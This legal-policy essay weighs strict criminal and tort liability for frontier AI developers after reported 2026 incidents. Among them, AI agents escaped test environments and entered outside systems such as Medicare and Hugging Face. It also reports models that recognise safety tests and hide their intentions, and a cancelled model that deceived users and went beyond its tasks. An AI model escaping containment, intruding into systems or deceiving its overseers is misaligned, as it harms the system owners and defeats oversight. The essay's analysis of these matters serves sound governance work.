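Even a victim that notices an attack may not know who is behind it. In May, an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a software registry, to temporarily stop accepting new users. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) says independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI agents, partly because some of the packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI has said it is investigating.

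The Australian agency could not have avoided the danger by choosing a different AI supplier, because someone else was using the model. Patients have even less control, since they can't secure Medicare's computers and few could manage without public health insurance. If an agent did reach their records, they would be as helpless as the people Frankfurter had in mind.

Yet Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated", which suggests that better security might have stopped it, and he advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is awkward coming from the company whose agent got in, but it has some merit. Criminals can use similar agents on purpose, so website owners will need stronger defences whatever the law requires of OpenAI. Those defences would also help against accidents in a developer's tests, since Hugging Face detected its intruders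 itself.

Self-protection is expensive and only partly effective. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Each would have to secure its own systems against agents that OpenAI could have contained. A large technology company may manage that, but a small charity probably will not.

### Lawsuits as an alternative

Outsiders have one advantage over customers in that they never agreed to a cap on damages or to arbitration. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that American tort law already requires developers to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. In one of its hypothetical cases, which resembles the intrusions of 2026, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines.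 The paper argues that the developer would plausibly have to pay for the damage its carelessness caused.

They still see tort law as a supplement to regulation. A victim has to show that the developer's conduct caused her loss, but someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that a model helped the thief. Cases can take years, and most settle before a court sets any rule. Negligence law may discourage companies from investigating dangers, because a plaintiff could later use their records to prove they were careless.

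Hacking laws offer little more. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets anyone who loses at least $5,000 bring a civil claim, but Dickinson Wright notes that the need to prove intent is an obstacle here too.

Some victims also have commercial reasons not to sue. Hugging Face chose a partnership with OpenAI instead, and other businesses may depend on a developer's models or want to keep quiet about their own weak security. Governments can have similar interests. The Australian government is keen to attract investment from American AI companies, according to The Straits Times, although it is also considering whether the Medicare breach broke Australian law. Dickinson Wright reports two lawsuits against OpenAI since its agents' intrusions came to light, one by a nonprofit group and the other by Florida's attorney general. Neither plaintiff was an organisation whose systems the agents had entered.

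The gaps in private law are a reason for the state to do more, but not necessarily to convict companies without proof of fault. Lawmakers could begin by making it easier to sue. At a hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed letting people sue AI developers over cyberattacks by the developers' AI agents, and making developers strictly liable for resulting deaths and serious injuries (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). The draft CLAIM Act would also help third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would make terms unenforceable if they waive customers' rights or unreasonably restrict liability (Mondaq, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*).

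Strict liability in tort would compensate victims without convicting careful companies of a crime. It would do little for people who never find out what happened to them, and those are the cases where a public prosecutor is most useful. But a prosecutor can act for them under a law that requires fault. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed criminal liability for developers that fail to take reasonable safeguards against hacking, but only if the developers knew, or had reason to know, that their agents were capable of it.

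### Whether the developer knows more

The argument from helplessness depends on the developer being able to find out what the public cannot. After something has gone wrong in its own tests, the developer usually can, because it holds the records. No outsider could have carried out the searches that OpenAI and Anthropic describe. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on a review of about 50 petabytes of data, using its models to look for incidents like the one in Australia. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breaches of the country's government websites, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

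OpenAI held the records but did not learn of the June intrusion until August. It has since begun to monitor models in real time during tests. Kwon told the inquiry that this had let the company warn the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours. The comparison rests on two incidents and the company's own account, but it suggests that OpenAI could have found the Medicare breach much sooner if it had been looking.

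The developer's advantage is smaller before anything has gone wrong. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told the Senate hearing that models increasingly recognise safety tests and will try to hide their true intentions. Even a careful developer may therefore be mistaken about what its model will do. A business customer may also know more than the developer about some dangers. A hospital, for instance, knows which patient records it has allowed an agent to open.

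The argument holds if the developer can find out more than the people it endangers can, even if it doesn't know everything.

Helplessness and wide distribution therefore support different offences. Wide distribution matters most for products with a billion users, though most of those users can decline to use the product or check some of its answers. When a developer's own tests go wrong, helplessness matters most, because the victims may be few but had no say and may never learn whom to blame. Helplessness is also a good reason to require developers to warn victims promptly. But a company that discovers a breach and delays telling the victim knows about the breach, so the law could punish the delay while still requiring a guilty mind.

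## Whether frontier developers have chosen a regulated trade

Wide distribution and a helpless public are reasons to protect people from a trade, but they don't explain why it would be fair to convict a company that tried hard to obey the law. Frankfurter and Burger answered that the defendants had gone into the business by choice. A company that chooses to enter such a trade knows, or can easily learn, that the law regulates it. By going ahead for profit, it accepts the conditions, including the risk of a conviction when something goes wrong.

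Companies train frontier models voluntarily. It is harder to say what rules they knew they would face and what they agreed to by continuing.

### The licensing argument

The fullest judicial statement of the argument is in the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group Inc. and Chedore* (1991). A travel agency had advertised holidays at "wholesale prices". Prosecutors alleged that it charged customers more than it had paid for the holidays, and prosecuted it for false advertising under the federal Competition Act. The Act put the burden on the advertiser to prove that it had taken reasonable care, which the agency argued violated the presumption of innocence. The Court upheld the burden, and its docket lists four of the nine judges as dissenting on that appeal.

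Justice Peter Cory, writing for himself and one colleague, explained why regulatory crimes could depart from the usual rules about fault. He reasoned that people who choose to take part in a regulated activity place themselves in a responsible relationship with the public. The law may therefore treat them as having agreed to certain conditions, above all to maintain a minimum standard of care. He added that people inside a business are best placed to control the harm it might do.

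This reasoning is known as the licensing argument, but the charge was false advertising, which was banned for every business, whether or not it needed a licence to trade. Cory was describing an implied bargain, which can exist wherever a business has fair warning of the rules.

The bargain Cory described was also milder than the American one. Canadian lawyers use "absolute liability" for crimes to which care is no defence and "strict liability" for crimes that allow a due diligence defence, and Cory was defending strict liability. On his account, someone who enters a regulated trade promises to be careful and to prove it if something goes wrong. A developer that proved it had taken all reasonable care would therefore be acquitted. Anyone who wants to convict that developer has to show that it agreed to more than this.

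A developer can choose whether to accept the conditions set by current law each time it starts a large training run, even if it was founded before that law existed. This responds to the objection that OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, could not have accepted such conditions when they entered the trade, because no legislature had yet passed a statute on frontier models. A new offence would only need to leave companies enough time between enactment and enforcement to comply or stop.

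Developers could also argue that competition leaves them little choice, since a careful company that dropped out would leave the field to careless ones. This may be a good reason to stay in the business, but staying is still a choice. A court would not excuse a dairy that watered its milk to keep up with rivals that did the same.

A more serious difficulty is that legislators can make any trade a regulated one. If entering a trade meant accepting whatever the statute said, a legislature could make anything an offence for bakers and justify their convictions on the ground that they chose to bake. The argument therefore has to limit what an entrant accepts. At a minimum, the rule must be public in advance and the entrant must be able to comply with it.

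### Danger as a warning

A company that has never read a regulation may still have had good reason to expect one. In *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp* (1971), the defendant shipped sulphuric and hydrofluosilicic acids without describing them on the shipping papers as corrosive liquids. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly violates" the shipping regulations. The trial judge dismissed the case because prosecutors had not alleged that the company knew about the regulation.

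The Supreme Court reinstated the charge. Justice William Douglas reasoned that dangerous products are so likely to be regulated that courts may presume anyone who knowingly handles them knows the rules. But a shipper who honestly believed the acid was distilled water would not be guilty, he wrote, and the presumption might be unfair for ordinary goods such as pencils and dental floss.

Douglas had taken the same approach two months earlier in *Freed*. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the defendants knew their hand grenades were unregistered, because hardly anyone would be surprised to learn that possessing grenades is not an innocent act. Justice William Brennan, who agreed with the result, pointed out that prosecutors still had to prove the defendants knew the objects were grenades.

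The Court refused to extend this reasoning to guns in *Staples v. United States* (1994). Officers had found a rifle in Staples's home that could fire automatically because somebody had filed down a part meant to prevent it. Federal law treated it as an unregistered machine gun. Staples said it had never fired automatically while he owned it. Justice Clarence Thomas accepted that guns are dangerous, but wrote that private individuals in the United States had a long tradition of owning them lawfully. Owning a rifle therefore does not alert anybody to the probability of strict regulation, so prosecutors had to prove that Staples knew his could fire automatically.

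The law treats hand grenades and rifles differently based on whether an ordinary person holding one would expect strict rules about it. The amount of harm cannot explain the difference, because rifles kill far more Americans than hand grenades do.

For AI, these cases are more informative about ignorance of law than about ignorance of fact. A developer that knows it has trained a frontier model is like the shipper who knew he had acid, and it could not use its ignorance of a containment rule as a defence. A developer that does not know its model can break out of a test environment is more like Staples, who knew he had a rifle but said he did not know what it could do. The general danger of the technology does not mean that a developer knows what its particular model can do.

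A legislature can avoid much of the problem by basing the definition of what it regulates on a fact the developer always knows. California's frontier AI statute covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, uses the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Companies plan and pay for that computing power in advance, so none would exceed the threshold by accident. The threshold therefore gives developers very clear notice, though it is a crude measure of danger, since a smaller model may be good at breaking into computers.

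### Who has had that warning

Frontier developers resemble the owners of acid and grenades more than the owners of rifles. Ordinary people have never trained frontier models at home, and the companies that train them test whether they can help with weapons and hacking. These companies also have good reason to expect regulation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 bills.

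A developer in the United States could point to signs that regulation is less likely. In September 2026 President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and dismissed industry leaders' calls for regulation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Since Douglas's presumption depends on how likely regulation is, a president who promises not to regulate weakens it a little. But he doesn't control state legislatures or the European Union, and both had passed laws by then.

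A business that runs agents is usually closer to Staples. Companies buy agents to answer customers or sort invoices, as openly and lawfully as they buy spreadsheets, and nothing about the purchase would alert them to a criminal rule that applies without fault. Lawmakers seem to think these businesses need advice more than policing. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Stop Rogue AI Act would direct a federal standards agency to write security standards for organisations that use agents.

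The business's use of the agent can change this. A contractor such as Irregular, which sets up environments where models practise breaking into computers, knows it is working with something hazardous. So does a company that gives an agent hacking tools and turns off its safeguards. Both have the kind of warning the shipper of acid had, even though neither trained a model.

People who alter open-weight models are the hardest group to classify. Someone who adjusts a model to write in the style of a local newspaper has no reason to think about criminal law. But a person who strips the safeguards from a highly capable model has knowingly stopped it from refusing dangerous requests, much like whoever filed down the part in Staples's rifle. Yet people openly share models altered in this way, and most of them have broken no law. Unless a legislature clearly prohibits the alteration and publicises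 the ban, many of them could truthfully say they thought it was allowed.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 already separate small alterations from large ones. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Almost no individual could afford that for a frontier model. But removing safeguards takes very little computing power, so the test exempts some of the riskiest alterations along with the harmless ones.

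A hobbyist who runs a downloaded model on a home computer has chosen a pastime rather than a regulated trade. He makes no profit that might lead him to accept special burdens, and he has no compliance staff to tell him about new rules. If an offence covered everyone who runs a capable model, the argument from choice would therefore not support applying it to most of them.

### The duties in force

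By the end of 2026, frontier developers were working under several laws written for them. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. Providers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training material, although some open-weight models are exempt from some of these requirements. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce risks on a European scale, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

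Those duties are binding and govern conduct, but they mostly depend on a model being placed on the European market. They may not cover a research prototype that a company never means to sell, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

California was the first American state to pass a statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Much of it concerns disclosure. Developers must publish reports on new models and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

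One duty in SB 53 goes beyond disclosure. Under *California § 22757.12* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The state requires the company to keep its promises but lets it decide most of what they contain. No developer could claim to be unaware of a rule it wrote itself, so this is about as clear a case of accepting a condition as there could be. But the company can revise the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons, so if breaking the framework were a crime, lawyers would quickly advise developers to promise less.

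New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar pattern. It requires large developers to publish a framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and register with the state. Officials can learn from registration who is in the business, but it does not let them refuse entry to a company they distrust.

Other measures depend on the developers' cooperation. In September 2026 California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 813* (2026), which sets up a system for approving independent organisations to assess AI models. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, as CIO Dive reported. The two laws regulate assessors and auditors but do not require developers to hire them.

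The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary too. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, dismisses it as self-regulation and says that the United States has no system of licensing or compulsory testing for frontier AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by early December.

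Frontier development is therefore a regulated trade, at least for large companies that do business in California or Europe. This partly answers the question about choice, because these companies know that legislators are watching them and have accepted some legal duties. But they have accepted only civil or administrative enforcement. A company that agreed to publish a framework and report incidents has not agreed to be convicted of a crime whenever an agent escapes. A legislature would have to announce that condition separately before it could claim that anyone had accepted it.

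### Whether the argument needs a licence

A licensing regime would make the bargain much more real, because a company would apply for a licence and either accept the authority's conditions or go without one. The laws described above have not required any developer to get permission to train or release a frontier model, so critics of an AI offence might say that the licensing argument fails.

The history of food and drug law suggests otherwise. When Buffalo Pharmacal shipped its mislabelled drugs, federal law did not require a company to get a licence or register before repacking ordinary medicines. Congress first made drug repackers register with the FDA in 1962. Food warehouses like Acme's had no general duty to register with the FDA until after the Bioterrorism Act of 2002. Dotterweich and Park were both convicted in trades that federal food and drug law let anyone enter.

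Some sellers did face stricter rules. Vaccine makers had needed a federal licence since 1902, and from 1938 a company had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The Act of 1914 also required narcotics dealers, such as those in *Balint*, to register with the tax authorities and pay a small annual tax. But Taft based his reasoning on the seller's ability to find out what he was selling, not on registration.

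Dotterweich and Park were both subject to a published rule that applied to everyone in their business. Congress had banned interstate shipments of adulterated and misbranded drugs in 1906, more than thirty years before Dotterweich's case. The FDA had given Acme an even more specific warning in a letter to Park, its president. The argument from choice therefore requires a published rule, but not a licence.

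There are published rules for frontier AI, but they are new and many are general. Food law can be vague too. It forbids holding food in insanitary conditions that may have contaminated it, but grocers knew that this meant keeping out rats. An AI statute that merely told developers to contain dangerous models would give less guidance, because the industry has less shared experience of what containment requires. To give developers the same warning that grocers had, legislators would probably have to specify some precautions.

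A licensing requirement would also let an authority check whether a company was competent before it began, and set conditions to suit its models. The authority could suspend the licence after a lapse without convicting anyone. Strict criminal liability would then be less necessary, because the state could quickly stop a careless developer without proving what its managers knew.

The bill that comes closest to creating such a system is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes pausing advanced development until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then need the government's authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models. Wilkins (2026) notes in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That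 Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the head of the new department could decide which models count as "advanced" and move the threshold as the technology changed. Each change would need to be publicised some time before it was enforced, or companies could lose the benefit of fair warning.

Even this bill would require prosecutors to prove a guilty mind for its most severe penalty, although its licence would support the argument from choice. Its prison terms of up to 20 years would apply to certain decision-makers and others who violate the law recklessly, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

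When Sanders and Casar presented the bill, it was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that voters have since given Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027. Trump remains president, however, and Wilkins writes that it is unclear whether more moderate Democrats will support the plan.

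The FRONTIER Act has more support from both parties and would not create a licence to develop models. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work, including internal use, if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A company that ignored such an order could face civil or criminal penalties, WLRN reports. Prosecutors would hardly need strict liability for that crime, because a company that disobeys an order addressed to it usually does so knowingly. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, was rewriting it in November.

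Two other proposals fall between a licence and an emergency power. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). An earlier bill, S. 2938, would set up federal testing of advanced systems in the Department of Energy and fine violators, according to a summary by Congress Docket. If either passed, developers would know in advance that the government might stop a release, which is much of the warning a licence provides.

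### What the developers have said themselves

Frontier developers have warned the public for years that their products might kill people, which grocers rarely do about their food. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license the most capable models and take the licence away from companies that broke its rules. OpenAI would find it hard to argue later that strict regulation came as a surprise.

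When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, it warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The discussion of risks fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the discussion at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The risks listed in Anthropic's filing include models that "resist shutdown" and models that get into other people's systems.

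The State of AI, a small news site, argues that this filing carries more weight than the company's essays. Talk of catastrophe had helped Anthropic stand out as the careful developer, but a company can be liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus. On this view, the filing is good evidence that Anthropic's managers know they are in a dangerous business and have decided to stay in it.

The same legal pressure also makes the document less revealing. Shareholders may sue if a risk the company left out comes true, so lawyers tend to include everything. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The filing's length alone therefore proves little about what anyone at Anthropic believes. After a close reading, the blogger thezvi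 concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot".

Anthropic's safety publications are better evidence, because they deal with particular models and the company's own controls. In one report of more than 100 pages, Anthropic assesses how much catastrophic risk its systems pose and describes how it monitors their use inside the company. A developer that writes such a report cannot then claim that it thought of its models as ordinary software.

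But relying heavily on these publications would create a bad incentive. If prosecutors could use a company's warnings to show that it had knowingly chosen a hazardous trade, its lawyers would tell it to publish less, and a developer that had never warned anyone would be better placed in court than one that had. The reasoning in *International Minerals* avoids this problem because Douglas asked what anybody handling acid ought to expect, and did not require the shipper to have acknowledged the danger. On the same approach, warnings from several leading developers help to show what the whole industry should expect, including companies that have published none.

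The warnings also bear on the other half of the premise, that a company in the trade can prevent violations with reasonable exertion. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic says in the filing that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. It also warns that models could improve too quickly for it to evaluate them. Both sides in a prosecution could use those passages, the prosecutor to show that Anthropic knew the danger and went ahead anyway, and Anthropic's lawyers to show that a careful company might still fail.

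## Reasonable care when safety methods are unsettled

Anthropic's admission that its safeguards may not be adequate is hard to reconcile with Jackson's assumption, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morissette* decision, that reasonable care will usually prevent a violation. The assumption was reasonable for the trades he had in mind. He cited an 1846 English case about a dealer who had no cause to suspect that his tobacco was adulterated. Baron Parke, one of the judges, pointed out that a dealer could examine his tobacco or get a warranty from the supplier. Acme's managers also had well-known remedies. They could seal holes, store food off the floor, set traps and look for droppings, and an inspector could check whether they had done so.

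Frontier developers have no such list, and their problem changes with every model. Warehouse rats are much the same from year to year, but each generation of models is better at breaking into computers. In autumn 2026, after working on containment since July, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its newly strengthened test environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents still found flaws that nobody had known about, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October.

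### Unclear rules and unattainable ones

Fair notice and feasibility are separate problems. A law that requires "appropriate" containment gives poor notice because a developer may not know what it forbids. A law that forbids any model from entering an outside computer without the owner's permission is clear, but a developer may not know how to obey it, and none can guarantee that it will comply.

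American developers faced the first problem in June 2026, when the federal government restricted the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a former White House staffer complained that officials had in effect created a licensing system whose requirements not even they knew. Frankfurter made drug shippers bear the risk because they could learn the rules before joining the trade, which a company can't do when the requirements are unknown.

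The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits how vague a criminal law can be, and courts are stricter when the crime requires no guilty mind. In *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down part of a Pennsylvania law that imposed duties on doctors performing abortions when the fetus was or might be viable. Justice Blackmun wrote that the law did not make clear when the duties applied, that experts would often disagree about viability, and that the state could convict a doctor who had made an honest mistake. The Court has since overruled its main abortion decisions, but this reasoning about vague criminal laws does not depend on them. A crime of releasing an "unsafe" model, with no fault requirement, would invite the same objection.

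Some open-ended crimes are valid, however. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld criminal penalties under antitrust law, observing that a person's fate often depends on judging a matter of degree the same way a jury later does. Competition lawyers had some earlier cases to guide them, though.

If legislators forbid a result, such as an escape, it is clear what counts as a violation, but nobody knows how to rule one out. If they require only reasonable precautions, a developer can comply but has to guess what a court will find reasonable. Listing specific precautions avoids both problems only if experts know which ones work and the list doesn't go out of date.

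### What developers have agreed to do

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most detailed attempt at a common standard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. It is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories that make the most capable models must assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, then report how each model compares. But each company sets its own level, so two companies could make opposite decisions about the same model and both follow the code.

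Companies' own safety frameworks leave similar gaps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with such policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership can reject the group's advice. An outsider could not tell from the phrase "sufficiently minimized" whether a particular release broke the rule. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, found related problems in Anthropic's first framework, including open-ended safety levels and numerical thresholds without rigorous justification.

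The frameworks also change quickly. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting a safety rulebook it considered outdated, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic had rewritten its own framework in February, dropping its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Yet in November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until January 2027, to improve its security and the model's behaviour, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A court that used Anthropic's written promises as the standard of care would have required less of the company in November than it chose to do.

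Some developers also keep separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026, covers models regulated by California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, but covers internal use only in some cases. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main policy. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that developers will write one document for the law and another for themselves. If so, the documents that are easiest to enforce legally may be poor evidence of what a company's own experts consider careful.

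In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a more demanding standard, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. A safety case requires the developer to show why its precautions are enough, not merely that it took them.

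OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for completing tasks. The guidelines cover containment, monitoring, checks on the training tasks and investigations of misbehaviour. They also ask staff to write down their objections in advance and senior leaders to approve the run. But OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to assess rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

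By 18 November OpenAI had added safety cases to its process, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on isolated test environments alone and that frontier training should have no live internet access. A jury judging the July tests today might find these lessons obvious, though OpenAI had not adopted them when the tests began. The earlier warnings are fairer evidence of carelessness, because OpenAI's staff had them at the time.

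Safety practices have converged on some points. METR found that companies' policies typically call for tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment, during training and afterwards. Leading developers also tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and since the summer they have emphasized isolation more. Anthropic now requires tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. They have not yet agreed on how much risk is acceptable, how to show that a model will behave well, or when a company must stop.

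### What tests can show

A test can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can show that a model is safe. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it deceived users about its actions more than its predecessor had, and sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking. A developer that ignored such results would be plainly careless, but it is much harder to know what to conclude when a test finds nothing.

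Part of the difficulty is that models outgrow the tests. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person takes. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May it warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already scored at least 16 hours. If a statute had set a limit of 20 hours, neither a developer nor a prosecutor could have used METR's test to show whether that model exceeded it.

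Some experimental evidence also supports Hobbhahn's warning to the Senate that models recognise safety tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both tests and real use and asked which were which. Given one of each at random, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. This ability makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use, although a model that can pick out tests when asked does not necessarily behave better in them. Newer models are more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they may be better at recognising tests.

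OpenAI tries to reduce this problem by monitoring models' written reasoning as well as their actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't, so the company also tests how well its monitors detect bad behaviour. Even so, OpenAI wrote in November that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", where alignment means a model's own tendency to behave as intended. It therefore depends heavily on containment during training.

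The capacity claim is therefore much weaker for frontier AI than for food. A developer can pass every test that other companies run and still lack good reason to be confident that its model is safe.

### How a court could judge care

Courts often decide whether a company was careless before its industry has settled on a standard. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. Developers therefore can't excuse a missing precaution just by showing that their rivals left it out too. Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can carry legal weight in negligence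 cases.

The tugboat court could tell what difference a radio would have made, but a court judging a frontier developer would have to estimate how much another month of testing or another layer of monitoring would have reduced the chance of an escape. Van der Merwe and colleagues noted in 2024 that courts had yet to work out what duty of care a frontier developer owes. The economist Steven Shavell concluded that this kind of difficulty favours strict liability.

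### Shavell's argument

In "Strict Liability versus Negligence" (1980), Shavell compared how the two rules affect a business that might injure strangers. Suppose it spends *x* on precautions, that *p(x)* is the probability of an accident after it has spent that much, and that an accident causes a loss of *L*. The total expected cost to society is:

*x + p(x)L*

The best level of precaution minimizes the sum of precaution spending and expected loss. Spending more is worthwhile only while each extra dollar reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar.

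In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a developer is about to run a hazardous test, and an escape would cost outsiders $100 million.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of escape | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $0 | 10% | $10m | $10m |
| Basic containment | $2m | 4% | $4m | $6m |
| Full isolation | $5m | 2% | $2m | $7m |

Basic containment is best. Full isolation prevents more escapes, but it costs an extra $3 million and reduces the expected loss by only $2 million.

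Under strict liability in tort, the developer pays for any escape, however careful it was. It therefore bears the total costs in the last column and chooses basic containment. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than due care. If the court correctly defines due care as basic containment, the developer will again choose basic containment, spending $2 million on it and owing nothing if a model escapes anyway.

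Negligence and strict liability lead to different results when the court sets the wrong standard of care. If the court demands full isolation, the developer will spend $5 million to avoid liability, and the total cost will rise to $7 million. If it accepts a careless industry's custom of doing nothing, the developer will do nothing, and outsiders will face an expected loss of $10 million. Under strict liability, the court only has to work out who caused the loss and how large it was, not which precautions were worthwhile.

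Strict liability also affects how many tests the developer runs. Suppose five successive tests are worth $12 million, $8 million, $5 million, $3 million and $1 million to it. Under negligence, each test costs the developer only the $2 million it spends on containment, so it runs four. But each test costs society $6 million in total, so the third and fourth do more harm than good. Under strict liability, the developer bears the full $6 million and stops after two. A court applying negligence would be unlikely to prevent the extra tests, because it considers how carefully a company ran a test, not whether it should have run so many.

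This result fits frontier AI in an important respect, because safety methods are unsettled. The less courts know about which precautions work, the stronger the case for letting the developer choose them and making it pay for any harm that results. The developer only needs to estimate the probabilities better than a jury would. It also has a reason to look for better precautions, because it keeps the savings.

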